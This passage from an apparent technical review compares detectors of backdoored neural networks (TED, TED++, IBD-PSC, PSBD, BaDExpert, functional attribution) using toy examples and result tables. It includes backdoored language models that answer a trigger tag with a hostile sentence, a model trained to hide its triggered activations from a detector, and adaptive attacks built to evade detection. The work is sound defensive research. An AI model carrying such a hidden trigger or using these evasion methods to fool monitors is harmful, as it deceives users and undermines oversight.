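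A triggered stop sign still has to get from "stop" to "speed limit" somewhere in the network. In the early layers its activations should resemble those of other stop signs, and only later should they move towards those of speed-limit signs. A clean speed-limit sign makes no such move. TED, short for topological evolution dynamics, follows this path with a rank at each layer ℓ:

R_ℓ(x) = the smallest k for which the k-th nearest trusted input belongs to the predicted class

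Suppose a network has four layers and the defender has six trusted images: two stop signs, two speed-limit signs and two warning signs. The network labels both a triggered stop sign and a clean speed-limit sign as "speed limit". The table lists the trusted images in order, starting with the nearest and stopping at the first speed-limit sign.

| Layer | Triggered stop sign | Rank | Clean speed-limit sign | Rank |
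|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stop, stop, warning, speed limit | 4 | warning, speed limit | 2 |
| 2 | stop, stop, speed limit | 3 | speed limit | 1 |
| 3 | stop, speed limit | 2 | speed limit | 1 |
| 4 | speed limit | 1 | speed limit | 1 |

A detector that read only the fourth layer would find no difference in rank. TED compares the whole sequences, (4, 3, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 1, 1), with those of trusted inputs. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main ways in which the trusted sequences vary, then rebuilds each new sequence from these alone. The squared error of this reconstruction is the suspicion score.

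If the trusted sequences are (1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 1, 1, 1) and (3, 1, 1, 1), they vary only in the first layer. PCA can then rebuild the clean sign's sequence with an error of 0. Its closest reconstruction of the triggered sign's sequence is (4, 1, 1, 1), which has an error of (3 − 1)² + (2 − 1)² = 5.

In *TED++*, Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later tested TED on CIFAR-10 with 20 trusted images per class. TED had an AUROC of 0.9996 against Mo and colleagues' backdoor, while STRIP did no better than chance. But TED's AUROC was only 0.74 against a simpler source-specific backdoor with a fixed trigger, and 0.76 against a blended pattern designed to make triggered and clean activations hard to separate.

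### TED++: a limit on distance

A rank shows which trusted input is nearest but not how near it is. Suppose that, in the second layer, trusted speed-limit signs lie within 2.5 units of one another, and a triggered image lies 9 units from the nearest of them and 10 units from every other trusted image. Its rank is 1, the same as an ordinary speed-limit sign's, even though it is far from all the trusted signs. Le and colleagues argue that this happens often because layers with many neurons have a lot of empty space around the clean activations, and distances in such spaces tend to become nearly equal.

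TED++ therefore adds a distance limit. At each layer, it takes the trusted inputs of a class that lie closest to the suspect input and finds the largest distance between any two of them. If the suspect input is farther than this from the nearest trusted input of its predicted class, TED++ gives it the worst possible rank, which equals the size of the trusted set. Le and colleagues describe the permitted region as a tube around the clean activations.

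In the toy case, suppose a second triggered image has the ranks (2, 1, 1, 1), which TED cannot distinguish from a clean sequence. If the image lies outside the tube in the second and third layers, TED++ changes its ranks to (2, 6, 6, 1), and the error rises from 0 to 25 + 25 = 50.

The next table gives AUROCs with only five trusted images per class.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, STRIP | CIFAR-10, TED | CIFAR-10, TED++ | Traffic signs, TED | Traffic signs, TED++ |
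|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Blended pattern | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Adaptive patch | 0.82 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Adaptive blended pattern | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Trojan attack | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Input-specific (InputAware) | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
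| Source-specific (TaCT) | 0.46 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Source-specific and input-specific (SSDT) | 0.49 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

TED++ raised the average AUROC from 0.83 to 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.91 to 0.96 on traffic signs. It helped most where TED had failed, but did slightly worse against some triggers that TED already detected well. The AUROC exceeded 0.95 in only 10 of these 18 cases, although Le and colleagues say it did so in almost all cases. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, it averaged 0.89 over four backdoors.

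STRIP's score of 0.99 on the input-specific trigger is hard to reconcile with Ma and colleagues' test of the same attack on CIFAR-10, where STRIP caught about a fifth of the triggered images. Differences in training may again explain the gap.

The limit on distance also makes TED++ less dependent on a large trusted set. With two trusted images per class, average AUROC fell to 0.69 on CIFAR-10 and 0.65 on traffic signs for TED, and to 0.95 and 0.88 for TED++. If some classes have no trusted images, TED++ replaces the predicted label with the most probable class that has them. With trusted images missing for 40% of the classes, its AUROC still averaged 0.88 on CIFAR-10.

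Le and colleagues give no false positive rates, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. With five trusted images per class, the AUROCs of TED and TED++ for each CIFAR-10 backdoor are multiples of 1/2,500, as they would be if each test used 50 clean and 50 triggered images. If so, the F1 score of 0.971 for the adaptive patch means that TED++ caught all 50 triggered images and flagged 3 of the 50 clean ones (6%). The F1 score of 0.917 for SSDT means that it caught all 50 and flagged 9 clean ones (18%). The AUROC for SSDT was 0.998, which means the ranking was almost perfect, so a stricter threshold would have removed most of these false alarms. However, the threshold has to be set using the 50 trusted images, which are too few to target a low false positive rate precisely.

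### Backdoors trained to look normal inside

A dishonest trainer can try to give triggered inputs the same activations as clean ones. Ma and colleagues tested Beatrix against this attack at several strengths on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) | Detected at 5% false positives | Detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 92.7 | 98.1 | 97.6 | 87.2 |
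| Medium | 89.8 | 94.6 | 83.3 | 51.7 |
| Strong | 69.5 | 85.1 | 40.5 | 14.0 |

At 1% false positives, Beatrix misses nearly half of the triggered images under the medium attack, though Ma and colleagues call the decline up to that strength slight. They emphasise that the strong attack ruins the classifier, but the medium attack lowers clean accuracy by about four percentage points compared with an ordinary backdoored network, which a user with no other network for comparison might not notice. On traffic signs, an attack of the same strength was much less effective, and Beatrix still caught 93.6% of triggered images at 1% false positives.

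The adaptive patch and adaptive blended pattern in the tests of TED++ also hide the difference between clean and triggered activations, but they were not designed to defeat TED++. *TED-LaST* (2025) reports that attacks can evade the original TED by distorting the path through the layers, and it proposes a stronger version. Le and colleagues argue that nobody has yet made triggered inputs completely inseparable from clean ones in every layer. An attacker can evade detection without achieving this, because a detector with a low false positive rate misses any triggered input whose score falls within the normal range.

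## Experiments that change parts of the network

The detectors in this section change the network and run the same input through it again. An attacker who trains the network can shape the activations that a detector uses, but may find it harder to control how the network behaves after the defender alters its weights. Most of these detectors test for over-robustness. All of them need white-box access, but the defender can prepare the altered networks before any suspicious input arrives.

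### Scaling up the later layers: IBD-PSC

SCALE-UP, the brightening test, cannot push a pixel past its maximum value. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *IBD-PSC*, point out that weights have no such limit, and they scale the network instead of the image. They work on the batch normalisation layers, which most modern image networks contain. Such a layer brings each activation a to a standard average and spread, then applies two learned numbers, a factor g and a shift b:

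output = g · (a − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + b

Here μ and σ² are the average and variance of the activations, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying both g and b by 1.5 makes the layer's output 1.5 times as large. The detector has four steps:

1. Start at the last normalisation layer and work back towards the input, scaling one more layer each time, until the altered network mislabels more than 60% of 100 trusted images. Call the number of scaled layers k.
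2. Make five altered networks, with the last k, k + 1, k + 2, k + 3 and k + 4 layers scaled.
3. Run the suspect image through all five and average their confidence in the label that the original network gave.
4. Raise an alarm if the average is above 0.9.

In an invented example, a clean image gets confidences of 0.80, 0.55, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15, which average 0.40. A triggered image gets 0.99, 0.98, 0.99, 0.97 and 0.96, which average 0.98, so the detector flags it.

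In a CIFAR-10 network without a backdoor, scaling more layers lowered confidence at almost the same rate for clean images and images with a trigger. In three backdoored networks, confidence fell for clean images but hardly changed for triggered ones. Hou and colleagues also prove that, if the activations follow a mixture of normal distributions, scaling one layer far enough makes a backdoored network assign any input to the target class. In practice, scaling a single layer required an unreasonably large factor, so they scale several layers by 1.5.

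The theorem also implies a weakness, because if scaling sends every image to the target class, a clean image from that class keeps its label and looks triggered. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, with false positive rates (in percent) for clean images of the target class and of the other classes.

| Trigger | AUROC, SCALE-UP | AUROC, IBD-PSC | False positives, target class | False positives, other classes |
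|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 0.962 | 1.000 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Blended pattern | 0.644 | 0.998 | 18.3 | 2.6 |
| Physical patch (PhysicalBA) | 0.969 | 0.972 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 0.672 | 0.984 | 69.2 | 8.2 |
| Invisible, input-specific (SSBA) | 0.942 | 1.000 | 17.2 | 0.6 |
| Image transformation (BATT) | 0.959 | 0.999 | 0.9 | 6.9 |

Hou and colleagues write that the detector works whether or not a clean image comes from the target class, but with the warping trigger it flagged more than two thirds of the clean images in that class. If all ten classes are equally common, the overall false positive rate for that network is about 14%. For most other triggers, the network lost confidence on clean images of the target class, as it did on those of other classes, and its predictions shifted towards classes that are hard to learn. Hou and colleagues call this unexpected, and their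 theorem doesn't explain it. A factor of 1.5 may be too small for the theorem to apply.

SCALE-UP did worse in the same test, flagging 54–94% of clean target-class images and 19–29% of clean images from other classes. On traffic signs and on 200 classes of larger photographs, IBD-PSC had an AUROC of at least 0.94 for all seven triggers in the main comparison. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 stayed above 0.98 when the poisoning rate fell from 10% to 2%. IBD-PSC takes about as long as other detectors if all the altered networks fit in memory together.

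Hou and colleagues also tested backdoors designed to evade the detector. The AUROC was 0.93 or higher in 11 of 12 tests and 0.82 in the other, which used a warping trigger. They attribute these results to the method's first step, because the layers the defender scales usually differ from those the attacker prepared for.

### Switching neurons off: PSBD

Another way to damage a network, besides enlarging its signals, is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons. Engineers normally use dropout during training to stop a network from relying too much on a few neurons. *PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a trained network and tracks how the predictions shift.

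The method is meant to clean up training data. The defender trains a network on a large collection of images, some of which may contain a trigger, and then looks for the poisoned ones. The defender also has a small set of clean, unlabeled images that were not used in training.

Li and colleagues first tried a standard measure of uncertainty, the spread of a network's confidence over repeated runs with dropout. The spread was clearly lower for images with a patch trigger than for clean images, but for images with a warping trigger it was sometimes as high as for clean images, or higher. They then counted how often dropout changed the predicted label. At a suitable dropout rate, the label changed in about 80% of runs on clean images and almost never on images with either trigger.

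On CIFAR-10, nearly all the clean images that changed label under dropout moved to the target class. Li and colleagues attribute this to "neuron bias", their term for some neurons becoming strongly tied to the target class during training because the trigger predicts that class so reliably. When dropout removes most of the detail in a clean image, these neurons determine the label. As evidence, they show that dropout makes the final activations for a clean image almost identical to those for the same image with a trigger, although the two normally look very different.

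The suspicion score uses confidences, which carry more information than labels:

PSU(x) = P(x) − (1/k) Σᵢ Pᵢ(x)

The score is P(x) minus the average of Pᵢ(x) over k runs with dropout, where P(x) is the confidence in the predicted label without dropout and Pᵢ(x) is the confidence in the same label in the i-th run. A low score suggests that the input contains a trigger. If confidence in a clean image's label drops from 0.96 to an average of 0.10, the score is 0.86. If confidence in a triggered image's label drops from 0.99 to an average of 0.98, the score is 0.01.

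The dropout rate must be high enough to disturb clean images but not so high that it also disables the trigger. PSBD considers rates that change about 80% of predictions on the clean set. From these it picks the rate at which the clean set and the suspect collection differ most in how often labels change, since only triggered images should cause such a difference. The threshold is the 25th percentile of the clean set's scores.

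The table gives average detection and false positive rates, in percent, for seven backdoors, most of them with 10% of the training images poisoned.

| Data | PSBD, detected | False positives | STRIP, detected | False positives | SCALE-UP, detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4 | 13.6 | 68.9 | 10.7 | 89.9 | 24.4 |
| Traffic signs | 95.5 | 19.2 | 61.4 | 9.9 | 45.4 | 33.8 |
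| TinyImageNet | 92.9 | 12.1 | 53.8 | 9.5 | 72.2 | 25.1 |

With 5% of the training images poisoned, PSBD still caught 94–97% of them on average. Losing 12–19% of the clean images may be acceptable in a training set, since the rest are usually enough to train on, but refusing that share of live inputs would not be. The share refused in live use would probably be even higher, because the threshold is set to flag a quarter of the clean images that the network has not seen in training. In the earlier example with 10 triggered inputs in 100,000, that would mean about 25,000 false alarms.

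A defender could choose a stricter threshold, but clean images of the target class would remain a problem. If dropout pushes other images into that class, images that already belong there are unlikely to leave it. They make up about a tenth of the clean images in CIFAR-10 and could account for much of the 13.6%. Choosing the dropout rate is also harder for live inputs, because PSBD relies on a large collection with many triggered images, which a defender who checks one input at a time doesn't have.

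On CIFAR-10, PSBD caught at least 96.7% of the triggered images from backdoors built to evade it, with 11–16% false positives. It did so after automatically raising the dropout rate from 0.7 to 0.8. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method is based mainly on observation and has little theory behind it, and they leave transformers and larger datasets to future work.

### Removing the normal skill: BaDExpert

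Scaling and dropout damage the whole network and rely on the backdoor surviving longer than the ability to classify normal inputs. BaDExpert, a detector by Xie and colleagues, targets that normal ability instead. It uses the copy described earlier, briefly retrained on wrong labels, which they call the backdoor expert. They give each trusted image the label of the next class in the list and train the copy on the images once, in small steps, because large steps might erase the backdoor too.

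A second copy does the opposite. It trains on the same trusted images with their correct labels, in much larger steps and for ten passes. This keeps most of the normal skill and weakens the backdoor. The suspicion score compares the confidence of the two copies in the label ỹ that the original network gave:

score(x) = (confidence of the repaired copy in ỹ) / (confidence of the expert copy in ỹ)

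A low score suggests that the input contains a trigger. Suppose, with invented values, that the original network labels a clean photograph "cat". The repaired copy gives "cat" a confidence of 0.95, and the expert copy, which no longer recognises cats, gives it 0.02. The score is the first confidence divided by the second, 0.95/0.02 = 47.5. For a triggered photograph that the original network labels "dog", the repaired copy might give "dog" 0.10 and the expert copy 0.98, for a score of about 0.10.

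Dividing the two numbers has a justification in statistics. If they were the true probabilities of the label for clean and for triggered inputs, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no other test with the same false positive rate would catch more triggers. Confidences from hastily retrained networks are rarely accurate probabilities, so in the experiments Xie and colleagues adjust the score. Writing r for the confidence of the repaired copy and e for that of the expert copy, they use the smaller of two numbers:

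r / (0.5 · e)  and  (1 − e) / (0.5 − r)

When r is 0.5 or more, a tiny positive number replaces 0.5 − r. This makes the second number so large that only the first one counts. The adjustment helps when the repair has not fully removed the backdoor. For example, if r is 0.40 and e is 0.999, the plain ratio is an unremarkable 0.40, but the second number is 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, which is very suspicious.

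On CIFAR-10, the AUROC averaged 0.990 over 12 backdoors and never fell below 0.961. At a false positive rate of 1%, average attack success fell from 97.2% to 5.1%, and average clean accuracy fell from 93.2% to 92.3%. The detector did worst on an input-specific trigger, where 16.3% of attacks still succeeded. In the example with 10 triggered inputs, a detector with these average rates would raise nine or ten correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the detector used about 6,000 trusted images and let through at most 4.9% of attacks on each of the five backdoored networks tested.

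For a blended pattern, the expert copy alone had an AUROC of about 0.95. The repaired copy alone did better with more than 1,000 trusted images but fell below 0.90 with fewer. Together, the two copies usually scored above 0.98, but this fell to 0.95 with 400 trusted images and 0.90 with 200.

For their attack success figures, Xie and colleagues set the thresholds so that exactly 1% of clean images raised an alarm. For real use, they suggest computing scores on the trusted images and setting the threshold so that the lowest 1% fall below it. But both copies have trained on those images. The repaired copy will have unusually high confidence in their correct labels and the expert copy unusually low confidence, which raises their scores above those of new clean images. The threshold would then be too high, and more than 1% of new clean images would fall below it. Setting the threshold on trusted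 images held back from training would avoid this.

An attacker could try to evade BaDExpert with a backdoor that depends on the network's ability to classify clean inputs, so that erasing one erases the other. All-to-all and source-specific backdoors are of this type, but BaDExpert still detected them with AUROCs of 0.955 and 0.975. The AUROC was 0.923 for a naturally occurring trigger in a network that nobody had tampered with. Xie and colleagues also designed a trigger to evade their own detector. It worked 73.5% of the time before filtering and gave the lowest AUROC, 0.870.

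### Many small changes: functional attribution

IBD-PSC, PSBD and BaDExpert all check whether a single prediction stays the same after the network is heavily damaged. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) instead make thousands of tiny changes to the weights and compare how the predictions for different inputs change, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. If two photographs of aeroplanes both depend on the same wing-detecting part of the network, a change that weakens this part should make the network less sure of both. A photograph that the network labels "aeroplane" because of a trigger depends on something else, so the network's confidence in that label should rise and fall in response to different changes.

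To generate the changes, the method takes a random walk through nearby weights. It starts at the trained weights w* and repeats the step

w_new = w − (ε/2) · [ (nβ/m) · ∇L(w) + γ · (w − w*) ] + √ε · noise

L(w) is the network's total error, or loss, on a batch of m images from a set of n clean ones, and ∇L(w) is the direction in which the loss grows fastest. Moving the weights in the opposite direction keeps the network working on clean images. The term with γ pulls the weights back towards w*, and the noise moves them randomly. ε sets the size of the steps, and β sets how strongly the loss influences them.

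At every step, the method records a loss for the test input and for each trusted input. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the current weights give to the label the original network predicted, so the method doesn't require the test input's correct label. An input's losses across the steps form its loss trace, and the suspicion score depends on how closely the test input's trace follows those of the trusted inputs. This table shows invented traces for five steps.

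| Input | Losses | Correlation with the trusted input | Concordance with the trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 | | |
| Clean | 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Triggered | 0.4, 0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Correlation measures only whether two traces rise and fall together. Concordance is also lower when they differ in average or spread, which helps because losses for triggered inputs tend to be higher and more variable. For images, the method averages the concordance values within each class of trusted inputs and keeps the highest average, since a clean image should resemble at least one class. It treats an image as suspicious if this highest average is low.

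### Why a backdoor should lie in flat directions

A network with a million weights can change in a million independent directions. Some are sharp, meaning that a small change to the weights in that direction greatly changes the loss on clean inputs. Most are flat, meaning that the loss hardly changes. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden backdoor has to sit mainly in flat directions, because one that used sharp directions would reduce accuracy on clean inputs and be noticed in ordinary testing.

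The next step connects this to the loss traces. For small changes, the covariance of the losses of two inputs z and z′ is approximately

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′)

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient, which lists how strongly each weight affects the loss on z. The Hessian H describes how sharply the loss on trusted inputs curves in each direction, and I is the identity matrix. If clean inputs have gradients only in sharp directions and triggered inputs have gradients only in flat ones, the expression is zero and the traces of clean and triggered inputs are uncorrelated.

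Real gradients are not so neatly separated, and even a small overlap can raise their correlation considerably. For example, with β = 1 and γ = 10, a sharp direction with a curvature of 100 gets a weight of 1/110, while a flat direction with a curvature of 0 gets a weight of 1/10, which is 11 times as large. The correlation between a trusted input's gradient and a triggered input's gradient is 0 if they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), but 0.34 if they are (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1).

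Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked the argument on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. For clean digits, 208 directions held 90% of the gradient's energy (its squared length). For triggered digits it took 1,605, so their gradients did spread further into the flat directions. For detection to work, a formula combining this spread with the overlap between gradients must exceed 1, and its value was 1.15, a narrow margin. If all gradients pointed the same way along every direction, the correlation with trusted inputs would be only about 7% higher for clean digits than for triggered ones. The gradients of clean and trusted digits agreed more often than those of triggered and trusted digits, and this probably accounts for much of the difference in correlation.

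The derivation also assumes that the loss has curvature in every direction, which is untrue of real networks. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore offer it as geometric intuition, and they have not checked it on larger models. The argument is least convincing for source-specific and all-to-all backdoors, which depend on the object's ordinary features and so should share sharp directions with clean inputs. The group's image tests used only backdoors that send every class to one target.

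### The BackdoorBench comparison

BackdoorBench is a public collection of ready-made backdoored networks, with published results for many defences. Some of these defences repair the network and others filter inputs, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues compare them by the defence effectiveness rating (DER):

DER = ( max(0, drop in attack success) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1 ) / 2

If a defence lowers attack success from 97% to 5% (a fall of 0.92) and clean accuracy from 93% to 92% (a fall of 0.01), its rating is (0.92 − 0.01 + 1)/2 = 0.955. A defence that changes neither rate scores 0.5. A rejected clean image counts as an error, as in the tests by Xie and colleagues.

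The comparison covers 25 combinations of seven backdoors and four datasets, with 5% of the training images poisoned. The table gives average ratings. ANP repairs a network by removing suspicious neurons.

| Data | ANP | STRIP | TeCo | Functional attribution, single inputs | Functional attribution, inputs judged together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.780 | 0.674 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
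| CIFAR-100 | 0.758 | 0.873 | 0.772 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| Traffic signs | 0.896 | 0.824 | 0.767 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.593 | 0.863 | 0.832 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.800 | 0.833 | 0.758 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

STRIP was the best of the seven older defences overall, at 0.833, while functional attribution with concordance reached 0.928 when it checked inputs one at a time. Two versions with plain correlation averaged 0.890 and 0.910, so the lead over STRIP does not depend on picking the best version. The lowest rating for functional attribution in any combination was 0.765, whereas STRIP fell to 0.5, no better than doing nothing, on two of the four networks with a warping trigger.

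These ratings are higher than a defender could count on. For STRIP, TeCo and functional attribution, Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best rating for each network, and choosing it this way requires triggered examples. This treats the detectors equally but favors them over the repair methods, which ran with default settings.

A detector can also get a high rating while raising many false alarms. One that caught every trigger and flagged 10% of clean images would score about 0.95, but it would raise about 10,000 false alarms in the example with 100,000 inputs.

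Judging inputs together raised the average to 0.972. This version compares the traces of all the test inputs with one another and with the trusted ones, then maps them so that similar traces lie close together. It treats an input as suspicious if it lies far from its nearest trusted neighbours. Lyons Keenan and colleagues think the gain comes partly from triggered inputs forming a group, because they all depend on the same backdoor. Nearly half of the test inputs contained a trigger, but ten among 100,000 might be too few to form a visible group. This version also doesn't suit systems that must answer immediately, because it needs a batch of inputs.

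With only 0.1% of the training images poisoned, the ratings were much lower: 0.63 for single inputs, 0.70 for inputs judged together and 0.59 for the strongest older defence. These low ratings could reflect weak triggers rather than poor detection. If a trigger works only 30% of the time, even a perfect defence scores 0.65, and Abad and colleagues found that triggers covering the whole image often work poorly when few images are poisoned.

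The comparison omits the simplest patch trigger because Lyons Keenan and colleagues could not reproduce its published attack success. It also omits the detection methods IBD-PSC, PSBD and BaDExpert. BaDExpert's average results on CIFAR-10 would give it a rating of about 0.956, but those results were measured on other networks, against other backdoors and at a fixed false positive rate, so they do not show which method is better.

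The main tests used about 5,000 clean images, half to steer the random walk and half as trusted inputs. Far fewer trusted inputs may be enough. With only 50, the version that averages correlations by class still detected a blended pattern on CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.988. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the inputs being detected, the AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Trusted images with a different trigger made no difference.

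### Language models and hidden activations

Because the method needs only losses, it also works on models that generate text. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained backdoors into two language models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, so that a trigger made them answer with a fixed hostile sentence. The trigger was either a tag in the prompt or a short biography showing that the user was a software engineer. They also trained another backdoored model to make its activations on triggered prompts appear normal when measured by a detector based on Mahalanobis distance. The table gives AUROCs computed only on prompts where the model behaved as intended.

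| Backdoored model | Mahalanobis distance | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, 2 billion, 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.999 |
| Tag, 2 billion, 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag, 8 billion, 4,096 training examples | 0.973 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| User's profession, 2 billion | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Tag, activations trained to look normal, 2 billion | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

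Hiding the activations hurt the Mahalanobis detector badly and TED somewhat, but had no effect on functional attribution. Lyons Keenan and colleagues call their method invariant to this attack, but the attacker was trying to evade a different detector. They report no test against an attacker who tries to make the loss traces of triggered and clean inputs move together.

The near-perfect scores may only reflect differences in the replies. Every triggered prompt led to the same short reply and every clean prompt to an ordinary answer, which could by itself make the traces differ. An experiment on arithmetic is evidence against this explanation. A model judged sums as true or false, and it was correct when the prompt named Alice but followed a consistently wrong rule when the prompt named Bob. The possible answers were the same for both. The method had only Alice's sums as trusted inputs and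 judged all test inputs together, and it separated Bob's sums from Alice's perfectly.

The method also reacts to inputs that contain no trigger. In a network without a backdoor, the version that judges inputs together detected adversarial examples with AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.98. The method also detected images unlike the training data about as well as detectors made for that purpose.

### The cost of sampling weights

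Functional attribution is slow because every input must pass through the network at every step of the random walk. With 2,000 steps, an image took 120 milliseconds on a fast graphics processor, compared with 3 for STRIP and 64 for TeCo. With about 250 steps, the method was nearly as accurate and took 15 milliseconds. A prompt took 12 seconds in the smaller language model and 26 in the larger one, while detectors that read activations took about 0.1 seconds in the smaller model.

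These times are averages over large batches that share one random walk. The walk does not depend on the test inputs, so a defender who receives images one at a time could store the sampled weights and reuse them. For the image network in these tests, which has about 11 million weights, 250 stored copies would need roughly 11 gigabytes. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest first screening inputs with a low-compute, activation-based detector whose threshold is low enough to miss few triggers. They would then run functional attribution only on the inputs it flags.

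## Tests across methods, harder conditions and practical use

Most of the results so far come from experiments that the detectors' designers set up, with triggers and settings they chose. Later studies tested some of these detectors on other backdoors, networks and tasks, and on networks without a backdoor, and several did much worse.

### Backdoors that still need the object

In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) examined the assumption, shared by many detectors, that a network learns the link between a trigger and its target class more easily than it learns what ordinary objects look like. Hou had led the design of IBD-PSC, the detector that scales up a network's later layers, so the study also tested the group's own earlier work.

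Detectors that brighten the image or scale the network's weights assume that a triggered image will keep its label. This is reasonable when every triggered image goes to one class, because the network can then ignore the rest of the image. In an all-to-all backdoor, the wrong label still depends on the object, so it changes when the network no longer recognises the object, just as it does for a clean image. In the untargeted backdoors, each poisoned training image had a random label, so the trigger does not keep the prediction at any particular label.

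Experiments on CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger and a warping trigger supported this explanation. The network learned single-target backdoors almost as soon as training began, but it learned all-to-all and untargeted backdoors more slowly than its normal task. When Hou and colleagues brightened images or altered the network's weights, its confidence in the labels produced by these slower-learned backdoors fell about as much as its confidence in the labels of clean images.

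The table gives average detection and false positive rates, in percent, calculated from the results that Hou and colleagues report for eight single-target, seven all-to-all and seven untargeted backdoors on CIFAR-10.

| Backdoor | SCALE-UP, detected | False positives | IBD-PSC, detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target class | 89.4 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 6.0 |
| All-to-all | 20.1 | 23.1 | 16.9 | 3.1 |
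| Untargeted | 9.2 | 22.6 | 7.3 | 5.7 |

SCALE-UP, the brightening test, flagged clean images more than twice as often as images with an untargeted trigger. (Two of IBD-PSC's all-to-all results are identical to the second decimal in both columns, so one may be a copying error, but correcting it would probably not change the picture.)

All these images came from the training set. The network had already seen each triggered image with its false label and may have memorised some of the random ones, so the untargeted results may not hold for live inputs. The argument about all-to-all backdoors does not depend on memorisation and should still apply. However, Xie and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.955 for BaDExpert against an all-to-all backdoor. Hou and colleagues did not test BaDExpert, but in their comparison CT, a related method that also erases the network's ordinary skill, caught at most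 15.5% of all-to-all images. It is unclear why the two results differ so much.

FLARE, the group's new method, takes the most unusual activation from each channel in every hidden layer and uses these values to sort the whole training set into two clusters. It caught at least 80% of poisoned images for every CIFAR-10 backdoor, with almost no false positives, so all-to-all and untargeted triggers do leave traces inside the network. These traces appear in different layers for different attacks, which favours detectors that read several layers. But FLARE needs thousands of images to form its clusters and cannot check a single input as it arrives.

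### Forecasts and screen actions instead of labels

*TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapted existing defences to time-series forecasting, where a network predicts the next values of several measurements, such as readings from traffic sensors. The attacker overwrites recent readings with a trigger that makes the network forecast a pattern the attacker chose. The experiments tested three forecasting networks on traffic, weather and electrical equipment datasets, using either a fixed random trigger or BackTime, which produces a different trigger for each input. The table gives the range of average AUROCs across the three datasets and compares running times with those of the network alone.

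| Detector | AUROC, fixed trigger | AUROC, BackTime | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.30–0.52 | 0.48–0.50 | 85–111 times as long |
| TeCo | 0.56–0.61 | 0.48–0.55 | 11–15 times as long |
| IBD-PSC | 0.32–0.38 | 0.39–0.49 | About 4 times as long |

The trigger appeared in only 30% of the channels (a channel is one series of measurements), so a score for the whole input mostly reflected clean channels. This is probably one reason for the poor results. Nguyen and colleagues give the same explanation for other defences that score whole inputs.

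The other reason is that the attacker sets the target forecast by adding a fixed pattern to the last reading before the trigger. If the pattern subtracts 10, the forecast is 40 for a sensor that last read 50 and 70 for one that last read 80. The triggered output therefore depends on the rest of the input, as in an all-to-all backdoor, so mixing in other data should change it.

The test shows that these detectors do not work on every kind of network. It provides little evidence of how well they work on classifiers, because a forecast has no label that can stay the same or change, and any alteration of the input may shift the forecast slightly. Nguyen and colleagues also had to adapt the detectors for the test, and their paper proposes a competing defence. The result is more relevant to classifiers that receive many channels at once, because a trigger in a few channels could be diluted in the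 same way.

*IDEA* (2026) tests detectors on agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen and choosing actions. For each backdoored agent, the detectors' thresholds were set on 1,000 clean steps to target a 1% false positive rate. STRIP caught 93.7% of steps with a patch trigger, at a false positive rate of 1.1%, but it caught no more than 16.9% of steps with any other trigger.

SCALE-UP never raised an alarm on clean or triggered steps. Its score can take only a few values. If more than 1% of clean steps get the highest score, limiting false alarms to 1% of clean steps requires setting the threshold at that score, which no input can exceed. AUROC would not have revealed this problem because it does not depend on a threshold.

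### A benchmark with default settings

Abad and colleagues, who had earlier compared triggers, published a study comparing defences in 2025. They reviewed 183 papers and ran more than 3,000 experiments with three image datasets, four networks and five attacks. Most of the defences they tested repair a network or clean its training data, but SCALE-UP and BaDExpert check individual inputs. They ran each defence with its default settings.

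The table gives average percentages for CIFAR-100 after each defence.

| Poisoning rate | Attack success, SCALE-UP | Attack success, BaDExpert | Clean accuracy, SCALE-UP | Clean accuracy, BaDExpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 62.4 | 82.4 |
| 0.5 | 48.6 | 66.8 | 62.2 | 81.0 |
| 1 | 62.4 | 73.9 | 63.2 | 82.1 |
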